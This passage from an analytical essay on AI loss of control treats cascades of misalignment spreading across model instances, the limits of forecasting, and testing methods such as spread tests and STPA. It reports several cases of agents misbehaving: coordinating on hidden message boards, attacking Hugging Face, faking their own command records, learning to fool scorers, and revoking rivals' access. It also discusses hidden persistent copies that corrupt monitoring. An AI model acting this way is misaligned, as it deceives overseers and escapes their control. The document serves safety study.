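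| 0.95 | 20 instances | About 4% | One or two |
| 1.5 | No finite average | About 58% | About 21 |

If R were 0.5, the company might never learn that anything had happened. At 0.95, it would probably have a puzzling incident every year. At 1.5, about 58% of cases would start an outbreak that grew until it ran out of instances or somebody stopped it, and the company would have an 83% chance of at least one outbreak in the first 30 days.

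Making ambitious goals rarer would help less than one might expect. With R at 1.5, the chance of an outbreak within a year would still be 88% if such goals were ten times rarer, whereas with R at 0.5, there would be practically no long chains even if they were ten times more common.

The Poisson assumption treats instances as deciding independently, but copies of one model might not. An R of 1.5 could mean that an instance's message reaches 15 others, each with a one in ten chance of adopting the goal. It could also mean that nine messages in ten persuade nobody and the tenth persuades every copy that reads it. The average is still 1.5, but an outbreak starts in only 10% of cases instead of 58%. Those outbreaks pass a thousand instances after three rounds of messages, compared with about fifteen rounds when the readers decide independently. So similarity between copies could make outbreaks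 rarer but leave people less time to react.

Anthropic argued in April that people would probably notice in time if a harmful plan or goal spread to hundreds of instances of Mythos Preview over a few days. The instances could communicate mainly through text that automated monitors or employees might read. Anthropic also expected that early attempts to spread such a plan or goal would probably fail or be easy to detect. It was less confident about messages between agents on the open internet, where there is less monitoring.

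This argument is reasonable for an outbreak that takes days, but weaker for one that takes an hour. It also assumes that whoever sees the message understands it and tells the right people. That did not happen at OpenAI, where staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack. Anthropic has missed problems too. According to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI led it to review its records.

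### When an accident becomes a plan

An AI that has gained power by accident may work out what it could do with that power. Carlsmith's example of the employee shows why this could change the AI's behaviour. Suppose the company pays $10 million into her account by mistake. She no longer has to hack anything, so her dislike of what she must do might fall from 3 to 0. With the other invented values unchanged, she would keep quiet about the money if she had more than a 56% chance of getting away with it, down from 67%. Her chance of getting away with it has probably risen too. Carlsmith similarly notes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company.

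Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of reasoning appeared. Researchers asked three instances of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. They soon assumed somebody was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own software as a rival's.

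Nobody had asked for control of the machine, and a programmer working alone would not have needed to fight for it. Yet in many runs one agent locked out the others and ended up with sole control. One instance of Mythos Preview started to consider a plan once it noticed that it already had the power it needed. It reasoned, "Since I have root, I could revoke u2 and u3's sudo access". Root is full control of a computer, and sudo access lets other users act with the same authority. The instance recognised that revoking their access would be very aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but it weighed that against an endless conflict that would make the machine unusable.

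Mallen describes how the same thing could happen with higher stakes. A fitness-seeker might start an unmonitored copy of itself for a minor reason, such as looking around without being watched. The copy could then realize that people will eventually find out what it did unless somebody stops them. Since it has already broken the rules and can think unobserved, a cover-up may look like the obvious next step. It might never have considered one if it had not first acted on a whim.

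Cosimo de' Medici had a political party before he understood what it could do, and AIs could similarly gain the means to take power over a whole society before any of them aimed to. Carlsmith uses the term "global vulnerability" for a situation in which people keep their power only because AIs choose not to take it, or because efforts to restrain the AIs succeed. Ordinary automation could lead to this situation. A plan to take power could then be short, because automation would already have done most of the work.

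But an AI system that notices it has gained power doesn't have to keep it, just as an employee who finds $10 million in her account can ring the bank. Some agents in Anthropic's experiment apologised, removed their malicious code, agreed a truce and asked for a human to step in.

### Would abler systems be surprised less often?

A more capable AI should be better at predicting the results of its actions, so unplanned gains of power might become rarer as models improve. Anthropic's experiment offers some support for this. Most conflicts with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were unresolved after four hours, while 98% of the 120 runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic thinks the older models did badly partly because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

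The improvement was less simple than that figure suggests, because the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching a truce with them. Anthropic concludes that more capable models can also use force more quickly. On an important machine, a lockout might do damage before the truce. The AI Security Institute's incident also showed that Mythos 5's good record with copies of itself did not extend to outsiders.

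Better prediction also helps less when everyone else is making the same prediction. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Any one agent could have predicted that asking more often would improve its own chances, and that would have been correct if the others had not done the same.

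An AI that foresees a harmful result may go ahead anyway. It might accept a little extra access as a side effect of finishing its task, as Chinese officials accepted an unequal number of boys and girls. The result would not surprise the AI, but the developer would be no safer. A weak model may attempt something hopeless because it doesn't realise it will fail, but Mowshowitz expects stronger models to wait until they are likely to succeed. Fewer accidents could therefore mean that models have become more careful about when to act.

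Power gained by accident may also be easy to lose, because an actor without a plan has usually not prepared to defend it. Cortés and Pizarro did not keep what they had won, and OpenAI's agents lost their first message board. This is a strong objection for present AI systems, because people can still end a run, delete a copy or change a password. I expect most accidental gains of access to end this way, just as most broken windows in Granovetter's city do not lead to a riot.

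This argument is less convincing where people depend on the systems they would have to remove. A bank can't replace all its software as quickly as it can dismiss a dishonest clerk. In Kulveit's account, there is no usurper to remove. An AI that loses its position may also leave something behind, such as a security hole or a message that later instances find. Its habits can survive too, as they did when OpenAI's agents built a second board.

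A deliberate planner would still be more dangerous than an AI that reached the same position by accident, because it could choose its moment, hide its preparations and coordinate its copies in advance. Mallen agrees that fitness-seekers are safer than AIs with a shared long-term aim, but argues that they are more likely. Nobody knows the real numbers, but if an accidental route were, say, a tenth as likely as a planned one to end in disaster and had twenty times as many chances to begin, it would account for twice as much of the risk.

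Planners can also make use of accidents. Lenin did not cause the February revolution, but he used it to take power. An AI or a person who wanted power could wait for a chain of unplanned automation failures, or offer rewards to many fitness-seekers that had no ambition to gain power themselves. A developer that had found every planner among its own models would still have to worry about planners elsewhere, and about how small a reward it would take to recruit its models.

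## Can anyone forecast what the actor cannot?

A developer that cannot expect to find a plan in its models' reasoning has to estimate how likely an unplanned chain of events is. It needs to forecast whether the system is fragile, when a cascade will start, how large it will grow, and who will gain from it. Someone can do well on one of these forecasts and have no chance on another.

Suppose a government is so weak that any of several common events would bring it down, and the chance of such an event is 2% every week. Its chance of surviving a year is 0.98⁵², or about 35%, so a forecaster can say with 65% confidence that it will fall within the year. But a forecaster who names the week has at most a 2% chance of being right. About a quarter of such governments would fall before the 15th week, half between the 15th and 69th weeks, and a quarter later. If twenty people are equally likely to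 take over, each has about a 3% chance of doing so within the year.

People who live under such a government learn little from a quiet year. The chance of a quiet year is 59% if the weekly risk is 1%, 35% if it is 2%, and still 12% if it is 4%. The weekly risk also doesn't measure how large an event will be, because similar triggers can start chains of very different lengths.

### The same songs in eight worlds

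Nobody can rerun 1917 to see how often Lenin wins, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) repeated something smaller, a market for songs, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided among eight separate "worlds", each starting with no downloads, and also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

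The researchers measured how good each song was by the choices of people who chose alone, without seeing the download counts. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular ones less popular, than in this group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the group that chose alone. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the songs listed in order of popularity, both effects were stronger.

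A forecaster could have predicted that each world would have big hits, but not which songs they would be. More information about the songs or the listeners would not have made that possible, because the worlds had the same songs and the same kind of listeners. Someone who saw only one world might still have concluded that its hits were obviously the best songs. Similarly, Machiavelli could observe only one history of Florence, and he credited Cosimo de' Medici with a deliberate plan.

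Unlike a song, Lenin and Cosimo could raise money, recruit allies and wait for a better time, so their preparations should have made them somewhat easier to pick in advance than a song of middling quality. However, Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets than in their experiment, where visitors to the site could take part only once and could not discuss the songs.

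### How far will it spread?

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times people on Twitter would pass on a link, using only information available before it was posted. They used 852 million tweets from February 2015, training their models on the first three weeks and testing them on the last. A perfect forecast would explain 100% of the variance in how many times links were passed on, and a forecast that always gave the average would explain none.

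| What the model used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| The content of the link and how it had done before | Well under 5% |
| Basic facts about the person posting it | Nearly 20% |
| The person's past success as well | 42% |
| The same, for the 183 million tweets with complete records | 48% |

The person's past success alone predicted the outcome almost as well as everything the team knew. Martin and colleagues conclude that much of the remaining variation is chance, though they cannot rule out that better data would help. They also simulated cascades on a network of 7 million accounts, where they could know everything in advance. Forecasts were much better there, but they got worse quickly when the shared links differed in appeal or the forecaster was slightly wrong about how appealing they were.

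Chance can limit even a perfectly informed forecaster. In a mix of equal numbers of two kinds of rumour, one with a reproduction number (R) of 0.5 and the other with 0.9, the first kind reaches 2 people on average and the second reaches 10. If the number of people each person passes the rumour to follows a Poisson distribution, the variance in total reach is R/(1−R)³, which is 4 for the first kind and 900 for the second. The average variance within a kind is therefore 452, while the difference between the two averages adds only 16. A forecaster who always knew which kind of rumour it was would explain 16/468, or about 3%, of the variance. The Twitter forecasts did better partly because accounts differ so much in how many followers see the first post.

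Averages are far easier to predict than individual outcomes. An earlier Twitter study, which Martin's team discusses, explained only about 34% of the variance in the size of individual cascades, but the agreement between average predicted sizes and average actual sizes was 98%. An insurer could use such a forecast, but it would not help much if an actor wanted to know what would happen to one particular message.

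Forecasts improve once a cascade is under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (Cheng, Adamic and colleagues, 2014) studied 150,572 photos posted on Facebook in June 2013 and shared at least five times. The task was to predict whether a photo with five shares would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time. The paper's method was right 79.5% of the time. Predictions based only on the timing of the first five shares were right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for predictions based only on the photo's content. It was also easier to predict whether a photo with 25 shares would reach 50 than whether one with five would reach ten.

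The team also followed separate cascades of the same photo. They ended at very different sizes, as the songs did, but after the first few shares the researchers could predict well which cascade would become the largest. This is consistent with the music experiment, because by then the forecaster had seen the effects of early luck that nobody could have predicted beforehand.

Predicting the next doubling is much easier than predicting the final size. A photo needs ten more doublings to go from five shares to more than 5,000, and if half of the remaining photos fail at each one, only one in 1,024 gets there. The method also requires somebody to watch the early growth and be able to act on it before the next doubling. A photo can take days to spread, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on the day after its announcement, and the message board that OpenAI's agents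 built in July 2026 had 53 members within three hours.

### Which countries are fragile?

In 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure. It later paid for a task force to forecast political instability, and *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) describes the task force's model. The researchers compared 117 country-years (one country in one year) that came two years before the start of a civil war, a collapse of democracy or a similar crisis with 351 country-years from countries in the same regions and years that stayed stable. They tried a large number of variables and needed only four: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The model classified about 80% of each group correctly.

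The type of government mattered most. Partial democracies whose politics had split into hostile blocs were the most dangerous, with odds of a crisis more than thirty times those of full autocracies.

For a stricter test, the researchers asked how well an analyst would have forecast events from 1995 to 2004 using only the data available before each forecast. The analyst would have flagged the fifth of the 1,246 country-years with the highest risk.

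| | Crisis two years later | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 233 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 |

This is a very good forecast of fragility, because 18 of the 21 crises came from the flagged fifth. It is a poor forecast of timing, because 93% of the flags were not followed by a crisis that year. Fourteen of the crises came from the top tenth, where the risk of a crisis was about 11% a year. At that rate, 44% of such countries would have a crisis within five years and 69% within ten, which agrees with the researchers' separate estimates of "almost half" and "nearly 70%". Even these countries had a weekly risk of only about 0.2%, roughly a tenth of the risk in the invented example above.

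The model was measuring conditions that change slowly. It did slightly better with data from one year before a crisis than from two, and was still right about 75% of the time with data from four years before. If it had been detecting triggers, its accuracy should have risen much more as the crisis approached.

At a 1995 symposium, Kuran argued that revolutions would keep surprising people, because citizens who hide their opinions also hide the information forecasters need. The sociologist Randall Collins, in the same symposium, was more hopeful about prediction. After the Arab uprisings, Kuran repeated his argument in *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, published by Project Syndicate.

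The success of Goldstone and colleagues does not refute Kuran. Even with a list of fragile countries, the year and the trigger can still come as a surprise. The researchers also did not count peaceful changes to democracy, such as most of those in eastern Europe in 1989. Their model would probably have rated East Germany as fairly safe in 1988, since it was a full autocracy with low infant mortality. Kuran expects people to hide their views most in such countries.

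The model's predictive power also declined. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) found that it peaked in 1995–2004, the same period in which the model was tested, and was relatively poor later. The Arab uprisings, which happened in autocracies, explain only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflicts had similar problems. The paper concludes that the causes of instability change over time. Later forecasters have kept the same general approach. For example, *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability* (Baillie, Howe and colleagues, 2021) uses the type of government, infant mortality and the number of years since the last crisis.

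Kuran seems right that nobody can forecast the date of a revolution, but his claim is too strong if it means that nobody can say anything useful beforehand. His own theory implies that some societies are nearer to a revolution than others, and *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) turned that theory into a computer simulation to study which conditions make political cascades more likely.

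### Warnings from slow recovery

Statistical models like Goldstone's learn from past crises. Another method looks for warning signs in the system itself, and in principle it works even if the system has never collapsed before. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* explains that a system recovers more slowly from disturbances when it is near a tipping point, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Because each disturbance lasts longer, successive measurements become more alike and the variance rises.

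In the simplest case, a share a of any disturbance remains after each step, while new random shocks keep arriving. The correlation between successive measurements is then a, and the variance is 1/(1−a²) times the variance of a single shock:

| Share left after each step | Steps until half has gone | Variance, as a multiple of one shock's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | About 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

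Granovetter's bell-curve crowd would show this effect. Suppose a few outsiders join a large crowd for one round and then leave. When the standard deviation of the thresholds is 10, about 21% of the disturbance carries over from each round to the next. At 12.2, just below the point where nearly everyone riots, about 91% carries over. Few people are rioting in either case, so a forecaster who only counted rioters would miss most of the danger.

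Such signals have preceded collapses of animal populations and sudden changes in ecosystems, according to *Probabilistic early warning signals*. But detecting them takes a lot of data. With 100 measurements and a true value of 0.9, the estimate of a has a standard error of about 0.04, so a forecaster could hardly tell 0.9 from 0.95. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting parts, the signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports in its title that the method did not give useful notice of a bee colony's collapse, although hives with a thermometer in each might seem ideal for it.

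False alarms are common too. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) notes that random shocks correlated over time can imitate slowing down, and that real slowing down can come before a gradual, harmless change.

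Some systems give no warning because they don't become less stable before a single large shock tips them over. Diamond's bank is an example, because a few nervous customers withdrawing their money don't lead others to do the same. A supervisor who watched how quickly withdrawals returned to normal after a small scare would see a healthy bank the day before the run.

Cascades between systems are also difficult to forecast. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) studied pairs in which one system tips and then pushes the other. In some cases, a forecaster could get a warning for the first system but not the second. The paper also warns that researchers can adjust their measurements and cut-offs until the signals fit every past collapse, only for those signals to fail on the next one.

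### AI forecasters and rare events

AI models have come close to the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about economics, politics and sport. In October 2025, the best model in ForecastBench, a public contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, had an error score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for a group of very accurate human forecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would match these forecasters in late 2026, and models have improved enough since then to make this plausible.

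The scores are a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. ForecastBench uses a version of the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If an event has a true chance of 2%, a forecaster who always says 2% will score 0.0196 on average, and one who always says 0% will score 0.0200. The difference is 0.0004, a fiftieth of the gap between the best model and the human forecasters. A model could therefore rank first without being any good at forecasting bank runs or revolutions.

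Scores from rare events alone would not settle the question quickly either, because such events are so few. Goldstone's team found 141 crises in about 7,500 country-years. An AI forecaster should still help identify fragility, since it can read all the accounts and inspection reports, and much of what made Silicon Valley Bank fragile was in such documents. It has less of an advantage in predicting the trigger, which often isn't documented until it happens.

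Asking several models may improve a forecast less than asking several people. People's errors partly cancel out when they know different things, but models can share the same error. The three coding models, for example, often made the same wrong predictions about which tasks they would complete.

### A forecaster checks her own errors

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, published an essay in August 2026 about what she had got wrong. Forecasters seldom do this in such detail. When the investigation began, she already knew that an attack had happened and that several models had taken part, so her task was easier than predicting it. She was still badly wrong about how it had happened:

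| | What Cotra expected | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale** | A few agents had broken out separately, or one agent had started several helpers. | About 1,200 agents were in contact, and 700 joined the attack. |
| **Messages** | Reports of agents leaving notes were garbled, or agents sometimes came across one another's files. | Agents had several message boards, including at least two places on the open internet. |
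| **Aim** | The agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. | They could already work out the answers, and mostly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer. |
| **Records** | Agents did not make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour, because nobody had seen them do it. | They had faked some of the commands in their own records. |

Cotra was also surprised by how readily agents risked their own tasks to help others.

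Most of these errors arose because Cotra pictured agents acting alone or in a small group that one of them controlled, and left out what they could do by reacting to one another. Even the aim depended on this interaction, because agents had pooled their work to find the general method of getting answers. The expectation about records was wrong for a different reason. It assumed that agents would keep behaving as they had before, a mistake that Merton blamed on habit. None of the errors was about how clever a single agent was, and a forecast based only on tests of separate agents would probably have gone wrong in the same way.

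The list may unintentionally overstate how much its author foresaw. She wrote it after learning the answers, and Fischhoff's experiments suggest that people who already know the answers remember having foreseen more than they did.

Cotra then judged that the attack was more than halfway from the cheating by AI agents that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also forecast that, within another six months, leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden and lasting copy of themselves running inside an AI company. Such copies might then corrupt the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of its work, while governments came to depend on the same systems. Her six-month estimate is only for when agents will be able to take the first step, not for when they will take it. Some readers misread it as a prediction of a takeover within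 six months.

So this is mainly a dated forecast of fragility. It is useful because it describes a condition that people can look for. The "more than halfway" claim is harder to use because it takes the distance between two events and assumes another jump of the same size, whereas cascades often depend on whether something is just above or just below a critical point. A forecaster may also overcorrect after a large error. The forecast will be difficult to score in February 2027, because if nobody has found a hidden copy by then, agents may be unable to maintain one, may not have tried, or may have hidden it well.

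### Can an AI forecast its own cascades?

An AI agent has one advantage over the schoolgirls on the train to Toyokawa if the others who will react are copies of the same model, because it can ask what it would do in their place. This could work well for a single reaction, but the agent must also know what each copy will have seen by the time it reacts. PHASEONE10841, the agent that started the largest message board, misunderstood why other agents were writing to it, even though they were near-copies of itself.

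A forecast can also change the outcome it describes, as Merton pointed out. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). They showed people in a similar music market false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. Most songs that appeared popular then became popular, but the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole.

To be accurate, a published forecast has to remain true after everyone has reacted to it. Whether such a forecast exists depends on how people react. Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a certain bank will have a run this week, and consider three invented towns:

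| How people react | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| The chance of a run is 5%, plus half of whatever figure is published. | 10% |
| People ignore any figure below 20%, so the chance stays at 5%. At 20% or more they panic, and it becomes 99%. | 5% and 99% |
| The chance is 80%, but if the published figure is 50% or more, the government rescues the bank and the chance falls to 5%. | None |

In the first town, an honest forecast doubles the risk. In the third, a forecast of 80% will be wrong, but it is the most useful forecast because it saves the bank. A system that withholds warnings when they would hurt its accuracy record would do harm there.

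The town that panics at 20% is the most troubling case because the system can publish either of two accurate forecasts, and its choice decides whether the bank survives. If its developer trained it only to minimize its Brier score, it would do better by publishing the forecast that causes the run. An accurate forecast of 99% has an expected score of 0.0099, compared with 0.0475 for an accurate forecast of 5%. The system would only need to have learned that alarming forecasts tend to come true, and would not need to want a bank run or power over banks.

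A partial remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a run if the system publishes nothing and the government does nothing. Locke made this kind of forecast about interest rates when he said what would happen if Parliament passed the law. An actor needs conditional forecasts anyway to compare the results of different steps. They give a clear answer in all three towns, provided they stay private until somebody has decided what to do.

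Keeping a forecast private helps less when the forecaster has many copies. If an AI system manages thousands of deposits and one instance concludes that a run is likely, the others may reach the same conclusion from the same news and withdraw at the same moment, even though none of them has published a forecast. An instance that foresees this has an even stronger reason to withdraw first.

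## What should be tested if catastrophe need not be intended?

Copies of one model can all react to the same news at once, so a developer that examines one copy's goals learns only part of what it needs to know. An auditor who searched the reasoning of OpenAI's agents on the evening of 8 July 2026 would apparently have found no plan to attack Hugging Face, although the attack began less than three days later.

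Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* explains how a clean result before release can be accurate and still mislead. A model that acquires a harmful aim only in use doesn't have to fool the auditors, as a model hiding its aims would, because it has no harmful aim yet when they test it. It might acquire one only when it can reach far more computing power than a test provides.

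Large tests can also miss rare problems. A model that shows no problem in 100,000 test runs could still cause thirty cases a day if the company runs it a million times a day.

Redwood Research compared companies' published reports and found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview discussed misalignment that spreads during use. The reports for Gemini 3.1, Grok 4.1, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not. Anthropic did not return to the subject in its overall assessment of the risk.

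### What a search for motives catches

Testing for bad intentions is still worthwhile, because a model that seeks power or readily deceives people is dangerous with or without a cascade. Models also differ a great deal in how they behave. In the AI Security Institute's incident, one model took nearly all the out-of-bounds actions.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 29 sets of tasks to score models on misaligned motives, ability to do harm and ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores to get an overall risk score. Across 13 models, this score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.54, but even that would help a company choose between models.

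Because the method multiplies the scores, a model with no misaligned motives gets a risk score of zero, however capable it is and however weak the monitoring. The simulations have the same limitation. Each combines a motive, an ability and a form of evasion, and a case counts as a failure only if the agent achieves the harmful objective without the monitor noticing. An agent that accidentally wrecked a shared database in full view of the monitor would not count. So the correlation is evidence mainly about harm that an agent pursues. However, Huang and colleagues define motives broadly enough to include curiosity, meaning exploration beyond the assigned task, which might have picked out some of the July agents.

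### Is loss of control only a matter of time?

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, puts more weight on the conditions around a model. Its *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), says that society is in a *state of vulnerability* when an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and access to cause loss of control once something sets it off. The *catalyst* that sets it off may be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", in which the system fails without having the wrong aims. For example, some older GPT models explained the word "distribute" when people asked about one very rare string of letters.

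Stix and colleagues use "loss of control" for events ranging from great damage that people can contain only with difficulty to human extinction. They call smaller events "deviations". The attack on Hugging Face was probably a deviation by this standard, which depends on economic damage.

Researchers don't agree on which abilities or tendencies would lead to loss of control, or at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend limits on three things outside the model. The *deployment context* is the job and the place where the system does it. Transcribing an army's old documents is much less dangerous than helping to choose its targets, and some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits. *Affordances* are the tools and resources available to the system, such as email or the ability to run code. *Permissions* are what the system may do with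 them. For example, an agent might be allowed to read a website but not post on it. A system should have only the affordances and permissions that its task requires.

A developer can apply these limits without knowing a model's goals. OpenAI's agents needed the package server to install software. According to OpenAI, they built their first message board with the login the company had given them, without exploiting any flaw. Stix and colleagues advise listing every action an affordance makes possible. A complete list for that login would have included leaving files for other agents.

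They expect such limits to weaken as AI becomes more useful and competitors remove theirs, until society reaches the state of vulnerability. From then on, they write, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". Even if researchers solved misalignment, nobody could guarantee that a system would never malfunction, so most paths from that state would end in loss of control.

This conclusion follows if every deployment carries the same independent risk. It may not follow if the risk falls over time, as these invented cases show:

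| Risk at each deployment | Total risk after 100 | After 1,000 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 63% | Over 99.99% | Practically 100% |
| 1% at first, then a tenth lower each time | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% at first, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, and so on | 5% | 7% | 13% |

In the second case, the total risk never rises above about 10%. In the third, loss of control is certain eventually, but the total risk would reach 50% only after about 10³⁰ deployments. The risks may not be independent either. If the 1% is the chance that every deployment shares a fatal flaw that would take effect immediately, a hundred deployments together are no riskier than one.

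The risk could fall if developers fixed the cause of every near miss. It could also rise, because newer models are more capable and may have broader permissions. Stix and colleagues note that each such change alters the risk, so one model's safe record is limited evidence about the next model. This is a good reason to worry, but they do not estimate the probability of losing control, and the claim that it is nearly inevitable depends on such an estimate.

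Their conclusion also follows largely from their definition, which describes a state in which a catalyst is enough to cause loss of control. Most malfunctions are harmless, like the wrong answer about the rare string, and most chains of events die out. Society could have thousands of catalysts and no loss of control if each one affected very little else. With deposit insurance, for example, rumours about banks continue but seldom start a run.

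Stix and colleagues partly accept this when they recommend keeping the danger permanently suspended through testing, oversight and emergency plans. If that can work, loss of control is not inevitable. They assume the worst because nobody can prove that a system is safe. That assumption may be sensible policy, but it does not show that the worst is likely.

### Does the problem spread?

If most catalysts are harmless unless they spread, developers should test for spread. In the usual test of safeguards, a *red team* of people playing the attacker decides everything the AI does. Alex Mallen's essay for Redwood Research proposes giving the red team control of only a small, possibly random, share of the AI's actions. The team succeeds only if it causes a safety failure elsewhere, through instances it does not control. The result depends on how those instances react and what connects them, so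 the test measures fragility. Mallen reports no results from this test.

Another kind of test places a model partway through misaligned work and checks whether it continues it. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* points out that one misaligned model may be enough to cause trouble if the work it leaves behind influences other models that had behaved well. Preliminary results suggest that leading models sometimes continue such work.

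Suppose a company runs 5,000 agents that save files in shared storage. To measure how instructions spread between agents, it leaves 100 harmless notes there. Each note contains an instruction to add a particular word to the reader's next report and leave a copy of the note. The storage deletes files after a day. On average, 12 agents read each note before it is deleted, and 5% of them follow the instruction. The reproduction number, R, is therefore 12 × 0.05, or 0.6, and an average chain has 2.5 notes, including the first.

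The company would find about 60 direct copies of its 100 notes. If the copies follow a Poisson distribution, it could be fairly sure that R was between 0.46 and 0.77. With only ten notes and six copies, R could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3, so the company would not know whether a chain could keep growing.

An employee who may never have heard of the notes then changes the storage to keep files for three days, so that agents don't have to repeat one another's work. If each note now has 36 readers, R is 1.8, and a single note has a 73% chance of starting a chain that grows until it runs short of new readers. The agents have not changed, so a test of their motives would give the same result as before. OpenAI says that security gaps often arise from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

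Harmless notes may not spread like harmful ones. An agent that would refuse to break into a server might still add a word to a report, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. The test could also understate it, because an agent stuck on an impossible task might be much more likely to pass on a way to cheat than a request to add a word. The company would need to try several kinds of note and give some agents tasks they cannot finish.

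### Working back from the failure

People can test whether problems spread through the shared storage only if somebody has thought of that possibility. Starting from the failure can reveal connections that nobody had thought to test.

In an ordinary stress test, a bank picks a shock, such as a rise in interest rates, and works out whether it would survive. In a *reverse stress test*, it assumes that it has failed and works out what could have caused the failure. For Diamond's imaginary bank, the cause is that patient depositors came to expect most of the others to withdraw. Silicon Valley Bank could have worked out how much money customers would have to withdraw in a day to close it, and which customers might leave together, even if it didn't believe such a run was likely.

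The company with 5,000 agents might start by supposing that staff have ordered the agents to stop, but the agents are still running. One possible reason is that the order goes through the shared storage, which is too busy to deliver it. An attack could overload the storage, but so could thousands of agents repeatedly trying to save the same file. In either case, the remedy is to send the order by a separate route. With this method, people can work back only from failures they can imagine, and tracing a path to disaster does not show how likely it is.

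Safety engineers have a more systematic method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is based on STAMP, a model that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system, which can happen even when no part has broken. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify how each command could be unsafe, and ask why that might happen. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, and stress that a system can become dangerous even if every AI in it works exactly as trained.

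For the company, one command to examine is the order to stop the agents:

| How the order could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it. | The employee on call sees the notes but doesn't know that they matter. |
| It does harm. | The agents stop halfway through repairing a database. |
| It comes too late. | The notes have already reached agents in another department. |
| It ends too soon. | Staff clear the storage and restart the same agents, which leave new notes. |

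The first and last examples resemble OpenAI's mistakes in June and July. None of the four requires an agent to want anything harmful.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies a threat actor, and some AI risks have no clear one. Harm that comes from interactions may be impossible to trace to any single agent. Chin recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for risks in which small failures combine or reinforce one another.

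STPA still needs work before it suits the company in the example. Barrett and colleagues studied a simple system and have not yet fully covered systems with several AI agents. Analysts may also map only the connections they intended. A map of OpenAI's tests in the spring of 2026 would probably have shown no links between agents, because the company meant to keep them apart. After OpenAI closed the routes its agents had misused, the agents found another way to leave messages on the rebuilt server. The map therefore has to include everything the agents share, whatever its official purpose.

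### When should a small anomaly stop a run?

Suppose stopping the company's agents costs $50,000 in lost work, and a cascade that nobody stops costs $50 million. The company should stop the agents whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds one in a thousand. This rule would save money on average even if nearly all the alarms that led to a stop were false.

The cost of stops adds up, though. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* (miclchen) reports that an OpenAI monitoring system flagged about 1,000 conversations as moderately serious, many of them from staff deliberately testing the models. It also caught every case that employees had reported independently. At $50,000 each, 1,000 stops would cost as much as the cascade. Staff may also react slowly to a real alarm after hundreds of false ones.

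Cheaper stops help with both problems. If the company could pause only the agents that use the affected storage, and save their work, a pause might cost $500. The pause would then be worthwhile even if the chance of a real cascade were one in 100,000, and employees would have less reason to argue about it.

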